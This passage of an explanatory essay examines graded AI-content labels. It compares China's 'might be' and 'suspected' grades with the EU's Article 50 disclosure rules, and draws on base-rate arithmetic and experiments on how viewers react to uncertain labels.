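| AI-generated | hidden label in the metadata | 1 | "This file has a label from an AI service." |
| Might be AI-generated | user's declaration | 2 | "The person who posted this says AI made it." |
| Suspected | visible AI label or other traces | 3 | "Our detector flagged this. We have no other evidence." |

The order of the checks also affects how often a "suspected" notice is right. Metadata and declarations remove many AI posts before the platform looks for traces, so a smaller share of the remaining posts is AI-made. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it checked a million posts, of which 200,000 were AI-made, it would flag 180,000 AI posts and 8,000 human ones. Removing some of the AI posts first would lower the number of correct flags but not the number of wrong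 ones, so a larger share of the notices would be wrong.

| AI posts found by the first two checks | AI posts left | Correct "suspected" notices | Wrong "suspected" notices | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 | 8,000 | 85% |
| 190,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 | 53% |

The detector is the same in every row. As more AI services add hidden labels and more users declare their AI use, a "suspected" notice becomes less reliable, even though the labelling system as a whole works better. A viewer who learned in the first year that these notices were nearly always right could later trust them far too much.

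According to Yu, China's major platforms put notices on more than 220 million items in the first four months. He doesn't break the total down by grade or report how many notices were wrong, so viewers have no figures showing how reliable a "suspected" notice is.

### Whether readers can tell "possible" from "suspected"

Few viewers could guess from the words alone that "might be" is based on a declaration and "suspected" on traces of AI generation. Even careful writers confuse the grades. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) describes how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, labels content that its creators haven't declared. The article calls this material "possibly" AI-generated in one passage and "suspected" in another, though those words belong to different grades under the Measures.

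Translations of the middle grade vary too. The English text of the Measures uses "might be", and Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* uses "possibly". Norton Rose Fulbright's *China's proposed AI labelling regulations*, which covers an earlier draft, calls the grades "definitely, likely or suspected". "Likely" means a better than even chance, whereas "possible" includes even very small chances.

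Yu cites a survey of internet users taken a month after the rules took effect. 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels worked as an alert and helped them identify AI content. Neither figure measures whether respondents understood the grades.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people what probabilities such words conveyed. The answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They also varied from person to person, partly according to views on climate change.

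When the numerical range appeared next to the word, people distinguished better between the terms, and their answers were closer to the official definitions. They also agreed more with one another, though some disagreement remained. Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern in 2014 with 25 samples from 24 countries.

A verdict of "likely AI" probably has the same weakness. One reader may take it to mean 60% and another 95%, and a reader who already distrusts the writer may choose the higher figure. A company that has measured how often its "likely AI" verdicts are right could print the range beside the verdict, much as GPTZero gives error rates for its verbal grades.

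The remedy is harder to apply to China's grades. A range clarifies the IPCC's words because they stand for probabilities that its scientists have judged, whereas "suspected" refers to a type of evidence. A platform that added "66–100%" to it without checking a sample of suspected posts would be inventing a probability. The correct range could also change within a year, as the example of a million posts shows.

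### How people react to "Suspected AI"

*The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an uncertain label makes people avoid a video. Chinese internet users took part in two online experiments, 371 in the first and 389 in the second. Each person watched three short videos on a mock video platform, modelled on Bilibili in the first experiment and on Douyin in the second. The videos had no label, a clear label ("Content generated by AI") or an ambiguous one ("Suspected AI, please verify").

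Afterwards, participants rated how certain they were about the tool used to make the video. They also rated three statements about avoidance, such as whether they intended to avoid similar videos. The table gives the average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Label | Certainty, first experiment | Certainty, second experiment | Avoidance, first experiment | Avoidance, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
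| None | 1.98 | 2.12 | 3.37 | 3.23 |
| Clear | 5.60 | 5.67 | 3.67 | no significant difference from no label |
| Ambiguous | 3.76 | 3.63 | 4.05 | 4.45 |

People avoided videos with the ambiguous label significantly more than videos with the clear label or no label. The effect was moderate in the first experiment (0.57 standard deviations compared with no label) and large in the second (0.88). The clear label made no significant difference in either experiment. Even with the ambiguous label, the average avoidance rating was only at or slightly above the middle of the scale, so most participants weren't refusing to watch such videos.

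The certainty ratings show that people notice the difference between "suspected" and a plain statement, but not what probability they attach to "suspected". Someone sure that AI had made the video and someone sure that a person had filmed it could give the same rating. The experiments also had no label equivalent to "might be AI-generated", so they can't show whether people distinguish China's two uncertain grades.

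Gong and colleagues attribute the avoidance to discomfort, which people felt because the video looked real while the label cast doubt on it. In the second experiment, discomfort averaged 3.79 without a label, 4.16 with the clear label and 5.44 with the ambiguous one. The explanation is plausible, but one of the three statements in the discomfort scale was about whether the video had made people question their beliefs about authenticity. A label that prompts viewers to verify the video would raise the discomfort score almost by definition.

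Only the ambiguous label included the instruction "please verify," and people may have disliked being given a task more than they disliked the uncertainty. A label with only the words "Suspected AI" might have put off fewer viewers. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not whether they scrolled past real videos.

In the second experiment, Gong and colleagues also mislabelled some videos, for example by labelling a human-made video as AI. Avoidance averaged 3.96 for wrong labels and 3.31 for correct ones. A creator whose human-made video gets a "suspected" label could therefore lose viewers both because the label is vague and because it is wrong.

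Gong and colleagues recommend that platforms show a label only when they are confident enough to make a definite statement. That would spare many honest creators, but it would hide the platform's doubts from viewers. A video with a 70% chance of being AI-made would look the same as one nobody had reason to question. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that people trust unlabelled pictures slightly more once they have seen labels on others. Some definite labels would also be wrong, because a platform that sets its threshold at 90% will label some human work "AI-generated".

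### Telling people that labels can be wrong

A platform could instead keep its labels simple and warn everyone that they can be wrong. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to test such a warning. Respondents imagine a social media platform that automatically labels AI-generated content. Half also learn that the system makes mistakes, leaving some AI content unlabeled and some human work wrongly labeled.

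Both groups then judge the same four posts, two true and two false. They say whether AI made each post, how accurate and trustworthy it is, how confident they are, and whether they would share or check it. By comparing the groups, researchers could see whether the warning makes people more careful about unlabelled posts or just makes them ignore the labels.

The paper doesn't report the results, because its purpose is to test a tool that finds flaws in questionnaires before researchers run the full study. The answers came from respondents simulated by a language model and from six people, three in each group, who took a paid pilot that also asked them to criticise the questions. Neither set of answers is evidence of what the warning does. Six people are far too few, and Hazra and colleagues used the simulated respondents to find badly worded questions, not to predict how the public would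 answer.

The simulation did expose a flaw in the questionnaire, which asked how often people had come across false information made with AI. Simulated respondents who were unfamiliar with AI tended to choose "not sure", saying they couldn't recognise it, while those who knew AI well tended to choose "often". The question therefore measured confidence in spotting AI more than contact with it. If real people answer the same way, much of the research that surveys how much AI content people see will have the same flaw.

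Even if a general warning that "labels can be wrong" works as intended, viewers still won't know how often errors occur or which kind is common. The warning is equally true of a system that errs on one post in 10,000 and one that errs on one in five. Viewers should be more cautious about unlabelled posts if the system often misses AI videos, and slower to accuse creators if it often labels human work as AI.

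### The European rules

Unlike China, the European Union doesn't ask anyone to grade how certain they are that content is AI-generated. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to make certain output detectable by machines as AI-generated or manipulated. It requires those who deploy the systems to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated or manipulated text.

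The text in question is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It doesn't need a label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A European news article without a label may therefore legally have been written largely by a chatbot.

According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the final code, published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and helps companies meet duties that apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that providers who sign the code agree to mark content in several layers, including digitally signed metadata.

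Reports differ on when the EU's labelling duties began. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) appeared on 2 August, while BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the start date as 2 December. Both dates have passed, and the later one probably marks the end of a grace period for AI systems that were already on the market.

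The European rules do not need grades because the company that publishes a deepfake makes the disclosure, and it knows that it used AI. A Chinese platform labels other people's posts and often has to infer how they were made.

A European viewer may still not know how much AI contributed. Article 50 covers both generated and manipulated content, so a wholly artificial video and a real one with an altered face can both need a disclosure. Experts working for the European Commission (2026) tried to address this in a March draft of the code. They proposed a common EU icon and encouraged a second, interactive layer with details of what was manipulated, while acknowledging that not every company would have the technology. If viewers have to tap the icon to see those details, Meta's experience suggests that very few will.

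### How sure and how much

As with detector scores, certainty and extent are separate matters, and a single percentage can hide the difference. Consider two articles submitted to a magazine that forbids AI text. The first writer admits that a chatbot wrote 35% of the article. The second article has a 35% chance of being entirely AI-written and is otherwise all human work. The expected AI share is the same in both cases:

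- first article: 100% × 35% = 35%
- second article: 35% × 100% = 35%

But the first writer has certainly broken the rule, and the second probably hasn't. The editor can ask the first writer to replace the AI passages, but she needs more evidence before asking the second to change anything.

China's grades would not help her with the first article, because a declaration gets the same "might be" label whether AI wrote one paragraph or all of them. A European disclosure would not help with the second, because it depends on the writer's honesty. A notice that covers both has to state separately how much of the article is attributed to AI and what the evidence is, for example: "Our detector attributes about a third of this article to AI. The writer has not confirmed this."

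European platforms may also eventually need graded labels. If they start labelling posts that nobody has disclosed as AI-generated, they will be inferring where those posts came from, as Chinese platforms do now. Using one icon for both posts flagged by a detector and posts disclosed by their creators would present the two as equally certain.
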